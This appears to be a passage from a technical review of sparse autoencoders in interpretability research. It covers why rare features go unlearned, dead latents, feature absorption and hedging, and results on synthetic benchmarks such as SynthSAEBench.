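Peng and colleagues offer the closest recent evidence that wider SAEs mainly add rarer features. About 70 percent of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents, and more frequent directions were more likely to have such matches. The wider SAEs had a similar number of broad latents and a longer tail of specific ones. Their mathematical guarantee of recovery is much weaker than the $1/N$ threshold, because it covers only features whose frequency is more than some constant times the combined frequency of all the features the SAE has no room for. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

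The effect may also occur in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looks for a latent that responds to purple underparts in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching latent showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the small number of such photographs in the data, but this is a single case, and the paper did not test the explanation by adding more of them.

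### Few examples to learn from

Even if a latent for a rare feature would lower the loss, training may never produce it. The main loss adjusts a latent's weights only on inputs where the latent fires, so a rare feature provides few useful updates. Chaudhry and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B with batches of 4,096 tokens. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear in about one batch in 2,400, and about 40 times in their run of 400 million tokens. Between those appearances, the latent may fire on other tokens, and the resulting updates can move its direction away from the rare feature.

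Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens. Going from 11.7 million alive latents to a billion would therefore take about 85 times the data and, if the share of dead latents stayed the same, about 7,300 times the compute.

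Measurements of the training loss suggest that the data needed grows somewhat more slowly. Templeton and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing power, the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of training steps. If the data needed grows as the 0.65 power of the number of latents, as Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, 85 times as many latents would need only about 18 times the data. But both groups judged the data needed by the total loss, which rare features hardly affect, so the loss can stop noticeably improving long before the SAE has learned its rarest features.

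### Latents that never fire

A dead latent adds to an SAE's width without helping it represent rarer features. The dead share tends to grow with width, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet, where it rose from 2 to 65 percent. On Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that tripling the width from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents raised the dead share from 77.4 to 89.4 percent after 50 million training tokens, so the number of alive latents rose only from about 3,700 to 5,200. On the attention outputs of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found dead shares of 84.8, 90.3 and 94.0 percent at widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, so quadrupling the width increased the number of alive latents by less than 60 percent.

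Too few examples are only one possible cause of dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty causes them when many dictionary directions are similar, because a small change in the activation can then abruptly change the best set of active latents. An SAE's simple encoder cannot reproduce these abrupt changes, and latents whose inputs end up negative on every token stay dead.

Their remedy adds a penalty on squared strengths, which makes the best solution change more smoothly, and varies the L1 penalty from latent to latent. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents of which about 128 fired per token, 39.3 percent of latents were dead, compared with 80.3 percent in a TopK SAE, but explained variance fell from 0.66 to 0.47. Neither SAE had an extra loss term to revive dead latents. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, with about 16 active latents per token, TopK had fewer dead latents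 than the new method.

It is doubtful whether the method helps with rare features. Its L1 penalty rises as a latent's average activity falls, up to ten times the ordinary rate. A latent for a rare feature has low average activity even if it fires strongly when the feature is present, so it may be penalised more just because the feature is rare. Chaudhry and colleagues themselves suspect that many latents remain dead because training is too short to activate very specialised ones.

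*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) identifies a cause of dead latents that is unrelated to how often features occur. In some models, a few activation dimensions have large values that barely change from input to input. Before training starts, a latent whose encoder points away from this constant offset always has a negative input and cannot fire. A latent that points along the offset fires constantly and can crowd out others in a TopK SAE. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the offset relative to the variation around it was a good predictor of the share of latents that were dead before training.

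Subtracting the average activation removes this cause of dead latents. With this correction, an SAE with 2,048 latents on the protein model ESM3 captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73. SAEs for all the language models in the study could be trained without dead latents under suitable settings, so the offset probably matters more for protein and image models. The offset is unlikely to fully explain the 65 percent of latents that were dead in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the dead share rose with SAE width on the same layer.

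Some latents that count as dead may just fire rarely. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 11.7 million tokens has about a 43 percent chance of not firing in such a sample. One that fires once in a billion tokens would almost certainly count as dead, even if it worked perfectly. Searching for very rare features therefore requires a much larger sample to determine which latents are alive. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, many apparently dead latents did fire occasionally, but far too rarely for the usual check to detect. They attribute this to training settling on a poor solution, so a latent that rarely fires does not necessarily represent a rare feature.

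### Agreement between training runs

Retraining an SAE from different random weights gives a partly different dictionary, and the differences are largest among rare latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens. They paired latents one to one between runs to maximize the total cosine similarity, ignoring sign.

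| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

At these rates, a latent in the rarest group fires between about 50 and 1,200 times over 500 million tokens. Agreement varies widely within the group, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some rare latents recur almost exactly. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were, and the ratings averaged 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a directional similarity above about 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

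The table groups latents by how often they fire, which may not match how often features occur. Song and colleagues therefore also used synthetic data with a long tail of rare features, and again found that frequent latents agreed better between runs. Scarce training data could explain this, since directions learned from few examples are less exact. The limit on width could also explain it, because many features near the threshold offer almost the same gain, so small differences between runs can decide which of them get a latent.

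Templeton and colleagues report only one SAE at each width for Claude 3 Sonnet. Another training run might have produced latents for some concepts near the threshold that had none, and failed to produce them for others that did.

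## Why a frequent feature can lack its own latent

The allocation rule ranks features one at a time, by the error each adds when it has no latent. But when two features occur together, a latent for the combination can lower the loss more than a latent for either feature alone. Even a very common feature may then have no latent that fires whenever it is present. This can happen because of the sparsity penalty, a shortage of latents, or an overly strict limit on how many latents may fire.

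The small numerical examples in this section are calculated rather than measured. Unless stated otherwise, their features are perpendicular and have strength 1.

### A latent for a common pair

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that a sparsity penalty can favour a latent for a frequent pair of features over one for a rarer third feature. Suppose a network represents the word "the", mathematical text and a rare third feature, and an SAE has three latents. "The" and mathematical text each occur without the other on 4 percent of tokens and together on another 2 percent. The third feature occurs alone on 0.1 percent. The features' error contributions are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.001 respectively, so under the allocation rule each feature gets one latent.

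The table compares that dictionary with one that has a latent for the pair, under an L0 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| | Dedicated latents | Combination latent |
|---|---|---|
| What the three latents fire on | "the"; maths; third feature | "the" without maths; maths without "the"; both |
| Firings per token | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.0121 | 0.0100 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0.0010 |
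| Total loss | 0.0121 | 0.0110 |

The combination latent gives a lower loss because it saves one firing on 2 percent of tokens, which reduces the loss by more than the error from the third feature increases it. The third feature now has no latent, and the latent for "the" fires on only two thirds of the word's occurrences. At this $\lambda$, the combination gives a lower loss whenever the third feature is less than a ninth as frequent as the pair. Under an L1 penalty the margin is narrower, 0.0116 against 0.0118, because one latent that represents two features has to fire more strongly.

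Lowering the penalty would give the third feature a latent, but Till doubts that any setting avoids combinations and still keeps the code sparse. Adding a fourth latent would also work here if the two common features always occur in the same proportion. If they occur together in two different proportions, each on 1 percent of tokens, each proportion needs its own combination latent. Each of these saves 0.001, slightly more than the 0.0009 saved by a latent for the third feature, so the third feature would get its own latent only if a fifth were added.

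In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an SAE with 512 latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents had two, one leaning towards complex analysis and the other towards topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's real features might be finer still. On Till's account, the network may have just a few features, such as "the", mathematics and topology, and the larger SAE has room for more of their combinations. He offers no experiment to distinguish these explanations. The similar directions of the split latents don't distinguish them either, because combinations that share a component for "the" would also point in similar directions.

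### Absorption by a more specific latent

A sparsity penalty has a stronger effect when one feature implies another. Every token that contains the word "short" also starts with S, so "short" is a child feature and "starts with S" is its parent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that an SAE can add the parent's direction to the child's latent and then keep the parent's latent inactive whenever the child is present. The paper calls this feature absorption.

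Their proof considers a family of dictionaries in which a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction $d_p$ has moved into the latent for the child, whose own direction is $d_c$:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $d_p-\delta d_c$ | $d_p$ |
| Child latent | $d_c$ | $d_c+\delta d_p$ |

If only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at strength 1, the child latent stays silent, and the reconstruction is exact. If both features are present, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

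$$(1-\delta)\,d_p+(d_c+\delta d_p)=d_p+d_c$$

This is also exact, whatever the value of $\delta$. The L1 penalty does depend on $\delta$. If the parent occurs alone with frequency $r$ and with the child with frequency $q$, the average total strength of the two latents is

$$r+q(2-\delta)$$

Full absorption ($\delta=1$) therefore saves $\lambda q$ compared with no absorption.

The child's decoder column grows longer as $\delta$ rises, but an L1 penalty on strength alone does not depend on that length. If the penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder column, as in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, full absorption still lowers the penalty by $(2-\sqrt2)\lambda q$, or about $0.59\lambda q$. Partial absorption does not lower an L0 penalty, because both latents keep firing until $\delta$ reaches 1, when the penalty falls by the full $\lambda q$.

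Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. The parent was present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent did not fire when the child was present, so its recall was 80 percent. The L1 coefficient was only 0.00003, but such a small penalty can be enough because the reconstruction error is the same at every $\delta$ and so does not counteract it.

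Absorption is less complete when the strengths of the parent and child features vary, because one combined latent holds the ratio between them constant. In a version of the toy model where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent fired weakly to correct the ratio. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption also appeared when the child occurred with the parent only 95 percent of the time.

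### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a spelling task, in which they gave the model a word and asked for its first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs matched the probes' F1 score.

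One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether the model used that component. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the S direction from the latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the first-letter information had moved into the latent for the word.

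Not every split hides a feature in this way. In layer 0, one latent responded to lowercase "l" and another to capital "L". Both were easy to recognise, and together they identified the letter much better than either did alone. Chanin and colleagues therefore first collected all the latents that clearly helped identify a letter. They counted an absorption only if the probe detected the letter, none of these latents was active, and a single other latent with a component along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer.

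By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and a few trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the parent's latent still fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

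The experiments show that absorption happens, but absorption rates may differ for other features. A first-letter feature is an unusual parent because it has thousands of words as children and each word determines its first letter.

### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

Absorption requires the child to have its own latent. If the SAE is too narrow to give it one, part of the child's direction ends up in the parent's latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this feature hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error rather than to the sparsity penalty.

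Suppose a parent is present on 25 percent of tokens, a child is present on a fifth of those, and the SAE has a single latent. A latent that points exactly along the parent leaves the child's whole error contribution of 0.05. Tilting the latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the child adds an error of $\sin^2\theta$ on the 20 percent of tokens where the parent is alone. On the 5 percent where both are present, it lowers the error from 1 to $1-\sin 2\theta$. The average is

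$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The error is smallest at about 13 degrees, where the latent contains 0.24 parts of the child's direction for every part of the parent's. At that angle the error is 0.038, which is 24 percent less than with a dedicated latent. The calculation leaves out the decoder bias, but training with the same frequencies gave a similar result. The trained latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent.

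A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens as a dedicated latent would. It can help if the child sometimes occurs alone, since a tilted latent may then fire on extra tokens. Chanin and colleagues tested a second feature that was present on 20 percent of the inputs that contained the first feature and 10 percent of those that did not. The latent mixed the two features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1.

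Hedging can also make a latent learn a negative component of another feature. This happened when the second feature was present on 10 percent of inputs that contained the first and 20 percent of inputs that didn't. The decoder bias supplies too much of the second feature when the first is present, so the latent subtracts some of it. Raising the penalty had no effect here, because the negative component does not make the latent fire more often. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features, whether they were positively or negatively correlated.

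If hedging occurs in SAEs trained on language models, adding latents to a trained SAE should remove the new latents' directions from the old latents. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained both the extended SAEs and unextended copies on another 250 million tokens. They measured how much the old latents' decoder columns differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference along random directions. The result was positive at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

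The random baseline may be too low. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both old and new latents probably favour those directions, so some overlap could arise without hedging. The large values in narrow SAEs are therefore more convincing evidence of hedging than the small values in wide SAEs.

One case shows the kind of overlap the theory predicts. The researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute. Links to style sheets are one common use of "rel", so the two latents plausibly form a parent and child.

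Hedging decreases with width while absorption increases, so changing the width tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff because their small nested dictionaries reduce absorption but are prone to hedging.

### Too few active latents

Features can also mix when an SAE has enough latents but can't activate enough of them at once. Suppose two features each occur alone on 4 percent of tokens and together on another 3 percent. A TopK SAE has a latent for each feature, but $k = 1$, so only one latent can fire per token. When both features are present, the SAE reconstructs only one, so dedicated latents leave an average error of 0.03.

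If each latent tilts towards the other feature by an angle $\theta$, the error has the same form as before:

$$0.08\,\sin^2\theta+0.03\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The error is lowest when each latent is tilted about 18 degrees toward the other feature, and so contains one part of that feature for every three parts of its own. The error is then 0.02, a third less than with the correct directions. If $k$ is 2, dedicated latents reconstruct every token exactly, but the tilted ones leave an error of 0.008 because they cannot represent one feature alone. To do so, one of them would have to fire at a negative strength.

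*Sparse but Wrong* reports this kind of mixing in trained SAEs. In a toy model with a true L0 of 2, even an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed features that tended to occur together. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for each contained a negative component of the other.

In the paper's larger toy model, where the true L0 is 11, every latent in an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were affected most. This may be because a frequent feature competes with others for a place on more tokens. At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many remained correct. When the true L0 is unknown, as it is for language models, setting the SAE's L0 somewhat too high therefore seems safer than setting it too low.

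### Whether parents return in wider dictionaries

Peng and colleagues dispute the idea that features simply break into finer pieces as SAEs grow. They extend their recovery theorem to families of one parent and two children, where the parent is present whenever either child is, and exactly one child is present at a time. With a suitable L0, a large enough dictionary contains latents that fire in nearly the same places as the parent and each child. This holds for any family whose parent is frequent enough compared with all the families the dictionary has no room for.

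One example is a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with some "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and the latent fires on every pet. With two, the best latents are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent.

Whether the third latent lowers the loss depends on how the strengths vary. If "pet" and "dog" always have strength 1, "pet plus dog" reconstructs them exactly. A separate latent for "pet" would then only add firings, so a sparsity penalty would exclude it at any width. If "pet" sometimes has strength 0.5 while "dog" has strength 1, the combined latent leaves an error of 0.125, which separate latents would remove.

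The theorem assumes that parent and child strengths vary widely and that the child can be stronger than the parent. Full absorption is then impossible without error, because the parent's latent would have to fire at the parent's strength minus the child's, which can be negative. The theorem also limits the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, so leaving a latent inactive does not by itself lower the loss. The absorption proof fixes both strengths at 1 and includes a penalty, so the two results are compatible. Which one better describes a real network depends on how its feature strengths vary and how the SAE enforces sparsity.

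Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only which inputs each latent fires on, not the latent's direction. If some of the parent's direction is removed from the child's latent and the parent's latent fires more strongly to compensate, the reconstruction is unchanged and both latents still fire on the same inputs.

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction by training TopK SAEs on two embedding models. For one model, the table gives the recall of the latent that best matched the prefix "a", separately for four longer prefixes.

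| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 131,072 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 |

With 2,048 latents, the "a" latent missed most inputs starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", and separate latents fired on those inputs instead. With 131,072 latents, the broad "a" latent reappeared, and each longer prefix also had its own latent. Across three hierarchies (prefixes, places and species), the average F1 score at every level was highest at one of the two largest widths.

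But $k$ also rose with width in these experiments, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip in recovery of the "a" prefix disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from too low an L0, and they suspect that the L1 penalty in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet was too high. The result supports the argument about L0 more than the idea that extra width brings parents back.

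It is unclear how far this carries over from SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts to SAEs trained on individual tokens. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in the wider Gemma Scope SAEs, but those had at most about 65,000 latents and an explicit penalty for each latent that fired. Repeating the first-letter test with more latents and a higher L0 would show whether the missing parent latents return in a language model.

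### Dictionaries that training actually finds

Most of these arguments compare the losses of possible dictionaries, but training may not find the one with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*) tested this with 256 synthetic features in 64 dimensions. Some were child features that occurred only with their parent features, and feature strengths varied between 1 and 2. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 at each of ten combinations of penalty, width and share of parent–child pairs.

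None of the 200 SAEs showed full recovery, in which every feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, or a merge, in which a latent closely matches a mixture of two features. This was true even when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but only 0.42 percent of features had a matching latent. The typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.7.

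Longer training did not change this. Doubling the number of updates at the setting with the best typical match raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs with the small random batches standard in practice, covering all 165 planned settings, and again found no full recoveries and no merges. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features. Width mattered more than the share of parent–child pairs. In the one direct comparison among the original 200 SAEs, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

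When one feature implies another, theory predicts that the best dictionary for the two has one latent for the parent and one for the pair. The trained SAEs did not learn this dictionary, but Plascencia does not conclude that training missed the best solution to its own loss. The prediction assumes that an ideal procedure chooses how strongly each latent activates, whereas an SAE has to compute this with a simple encoder. With 256 overlapping features, the best SAE may look quite different from the two-feature prediction.

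Having too many active latents may also explain why a frequent feature lacked its own latent. A typical input contained at most about eight features, but between 75 and 123 latents fired. This count includes latents that fired extremely weakly, so it may exaggerate the difference. Still, the strongest penalty did not produce the sparsest code, and none of the ten settings came close to the true L0. Training TopK SAEs with $k$ near 8 on the same data would help show whether the wrong L0 caused the failure.

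## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Plascencia could count the features with no matching latent only because the data were synthetic. In such tests, the experimenter chooses every feature's direction, frequency and strength, then adds up the features present in each input to make artificial activations. The experimenter trains the SAE only on these activations, then compares its latents with the known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs are based on the assumption that features are linear directions, so a design that fails on synthetic data built from such directions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

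### How to score recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, as Song and colleagues paired latents between runs, and averages the cosine similarity between the paired directions. If an SAE has 4,096 latents and the data have 16,384 features, there are only 4,096 pairs, so the SAE could have a perfect MCC of 1 while three quarters of the features have no latent.

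Uniqueness measures duplication among latents. Each latent has a closest feature, and uniqueness is the number of different closest features divided by the number of latents. If four latents are closest to features A, A, B and C, uniqueness is 0.75.

To test whether latents fire on the right inputs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute each latent's F1 score for its closest feature and average over latents. This average also leaves out features that are not the closest match for any latent. For rare features, *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) pairs latents with features one to one and averages F1 over the least frequent quarter of the features, so a missing rare feature lowers the score.

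### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present on an average input. Feature frequencies fall from 40 percent to 0.05 percent along a Zipf-like curve with exponent 0.5, while average strength falls only from 5 to 4, so features differ in their contribution to reconstruction error mostly because they differ in frequency. The benchmark groups 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. A child can occur only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together. The standard SAE, with 4,096 latents, trains on 200 million samples.

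Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE types at L0 values from 15 to 45. The nested Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. No SAE type came close to perfect F1 at any setting.

Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain enough information to detect those features almost perfectly. The comparison with latents somewhat favours the probes, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero.

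Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. These SAEs pick the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with the remainder. When many directions overlap, some latent will usually fit the remainder even if its feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, down to 256. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for the other SAE types.

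How well Matching Pursuit recovers the true features depends on the training setup. Vafaii and colleagues ran a version of the benchmark in which a child's strength did not depend on its parent's. In 768 dimensions, Matching Pursuit had an MCC of 0.71, close behind JumpReLU at 0.74 and Matryoshka at 0.76. In 256 dimensions, it had 0.68, well ahead of JumpReLU at 0.56 and Matryoshka at 0.51. Explained variance can overstate recovery, but a high value doesn't indicate that the learned directions are bad.

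Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied how much each feature's strength changes between occurrences. More variation improved MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE type. They argue this is because strong occurrences make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. Part of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. At the largest standard deviation, 10, about a third of the strengths drawn are negative and become zero. Those features still count as present under the paper's definition, though they add nothing to the activation for an SAE to detect.

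### Similar error, different recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had an L0 of 20, matching the average number of active features per input. They also had one latent per feature, so a shortage of latents could not explain a missing feature.

In the first version, every feature occurred on 0.625 percent of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit of 20 active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

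In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6 percent. All four types of autoencoder explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency and missed some of the most frequent ones.

With the frequencies chosen here, the reconstruction error depends little on whether the rare features get their own latents. All features have the same distribution of strengths, so a feature's error contribution is proportional to its frequency. By calculation, the most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of the total error contribution, and the most frequent 43 percent for nearly 99 percent. Dedicated latents for all the remaining features would raise explained variance by little more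 than one percentage point. Most of the TopK SAE's remaining error therefore probably comes from firing the wrong latents, or firing them at the wrong strengths, rather than from the 57 percent of features it missed.

Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that more realistic data would only be harder is doubtful, because 100 dimensions force features to overlap much more than they would in a language model. With 3,200 random directions, a feature's calculated cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is roughly 0.35. In SynthSAEBench it is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same value in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

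Korznikov and colleagues also trained the same four types on SynthSAEBench and measured how closely features and latents matched in direction. With $k=100$, the average best similarity was 0.83 for TopK, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. TopK also had the highest explained variance, 0.947, so it was best on both measures. Matryoshka came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, which did not include TopK. The two studies used different scores and training settings, and either difference could change the ranking, so one synthetic comparison is weak evidence that a type of SAE is better in general.

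### Why rare features learn slowly

In Korznikov and colleagues' second test, rare features went missing although there were enough latents for all of them. One reason is that gradient descent learns their directions more slowly. Suppose a latent fires at the correct strength $a$ whenever its feature is present, but its direction is wrong by a small vector $e$. The average error this causes, and the gradient that corrects it, are

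$$p\,a^2\|e\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,p\,a^2\,e$$

The factor $pa^2$ is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction error, and here it also determines how quickly plain gradient descent improves the latent. A feature that is equally strong but a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a version of this for many overlapping features, each either absent or present at strength 1. If there are $K$ features and the $i$-th most common has frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least $K^\alpha$ times as long to learn as the fastest. For 16,384 features, that is a factor of 128 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 16,384 at $\alpha=1$. Adam, which most SAE training uses, rescales the update for each weight. Under simplifying assumptions, this lowers the minimum ratio to $K^{\alpha/2}$, which is about 11 at $\alpha=0.5$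 and 128 at $\alpha=1$. The proof holds fixed which latents are active on each input, so it covers how a latent's direction improves once it responds to a feature, but not how it comes to respond to that feature.

The paper's own method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with a procedure that repeatedly adjusts, for each input, the probability that each latent is active. During this procedure, a latent that already accounts for part of the input suppresses others with similar directions. BeFOND then divides out the effect of frequency when it updates the dictionary, but this correction is exact only under conditions that real training meets approximately.

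To test rare features, Vafaii and colleagues gave each method 16,384 latents, one for every feature in SynthSAEBench. BeFOND scored highest on MCC, F1 over all features, and F1 over the rarest quarter of features. After 1,000 updates, each on 2,048 samples, its F1 on the rarest quarter was 0.280 and its MCC was 0.500. Two variants that updated the dictionary with ordinary gradients had not reached either score after 100,000 updates. The researchers tuned each variant separately, so they differed in more than the dictionary update.

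An F1 of 0.280 is still low, but the comparison helps distinguish slow learning from a lack of examples. The rarest features in this benchmark occur once in 2,000 samples, or about 1,000 times in those first two million samples. The ordinary variants had a hundred times as many examples and still did worse, so they were probably limited by how training used the examples. However, in one measurement, the method took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE.

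### More features and longer tails

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of features and how steeply their frequencies fall off. Their data have 768 dimensions and about 60 features per input. They tested every combination of four feature counts, from 3,072 to 12,288, and four Zipf exponents, 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. At an exponent of 0, all features are equally frequent, and a higher exponent gives a longer tail of rare ones. For each of the 16 settings, they trained for five passes over a million samples.

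The SAEs generally recovered both directions and strengths well when features were few and their frequencies were fairly even. Recovery fell sharply as the number of features grew and the frequency distribution's tail became longer. The table shows two of the six SAE types at an exponent of 0. Direction match is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one pairing.

| Features | ReLU: direction match | ReLU: explained variance | TopK: direction match | TopK: explained variance |
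|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.982 | 0.812 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.810 | 0.646 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.434 | 0.227 | 0.403 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.400 |

Recovery can evidently fail even without a long tail of rare features. With 12,288 equally frequent features, the TopK SAE's direction match was 0.181, not far above the roughly 0.14 that a random direction would have with its nearest feature. Korznikov and colleagues' near-perfect result for TopK therefore does not hold in every simple setting.

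Within each SAE type, explained variance and direction match fell together, but comparing different types by explained variance could be misleading. With 12,288 features, TopK explained more variance than ReLU but matched the directions less well. The ReLU SAE with 3,072 features matched the directions nearly perfectly with an explained variance of 0.659. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the BatchTopK SAE had about the same explained variance but recovered 3 of 3,200 features. These two results come from different data, but no single value of explained variance can serve as a general threshold for good recovery.

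The ReLU SAE's error came largely from its encoder. Choi and colleagues kept its dictionary fixed and solved for the best sparse set of strengths on each input. With 3,072 features, explained variance rose from 0.659 to 0.885, and the correlation between the recovered and true strengths rose from 0.833 to 0.975. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.157 to 0.168, because the dictionary lacked the right directions.

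Their method, ConSDL, solves for the strengths in this way throughout training. It first finds a sparse solution with an L1 penalty, then refits the strengths of the active latents to undo shrinkage, then updates the dictionary. It also penalises latents that fire together and point in very similar directions. ConSDL recovered directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with the longest tails. The data therefore contained enough information to identify even the rare features, but the ordinary SAEs failed to extract it.

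### From synthetic data to real models

Choi and colleagues point out that whether SAEs succeed depends on the settings, and nobody knows which of their settings is most like a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. Their benchmark includes correlations and hierarchies among features, but every feature is a single direction.

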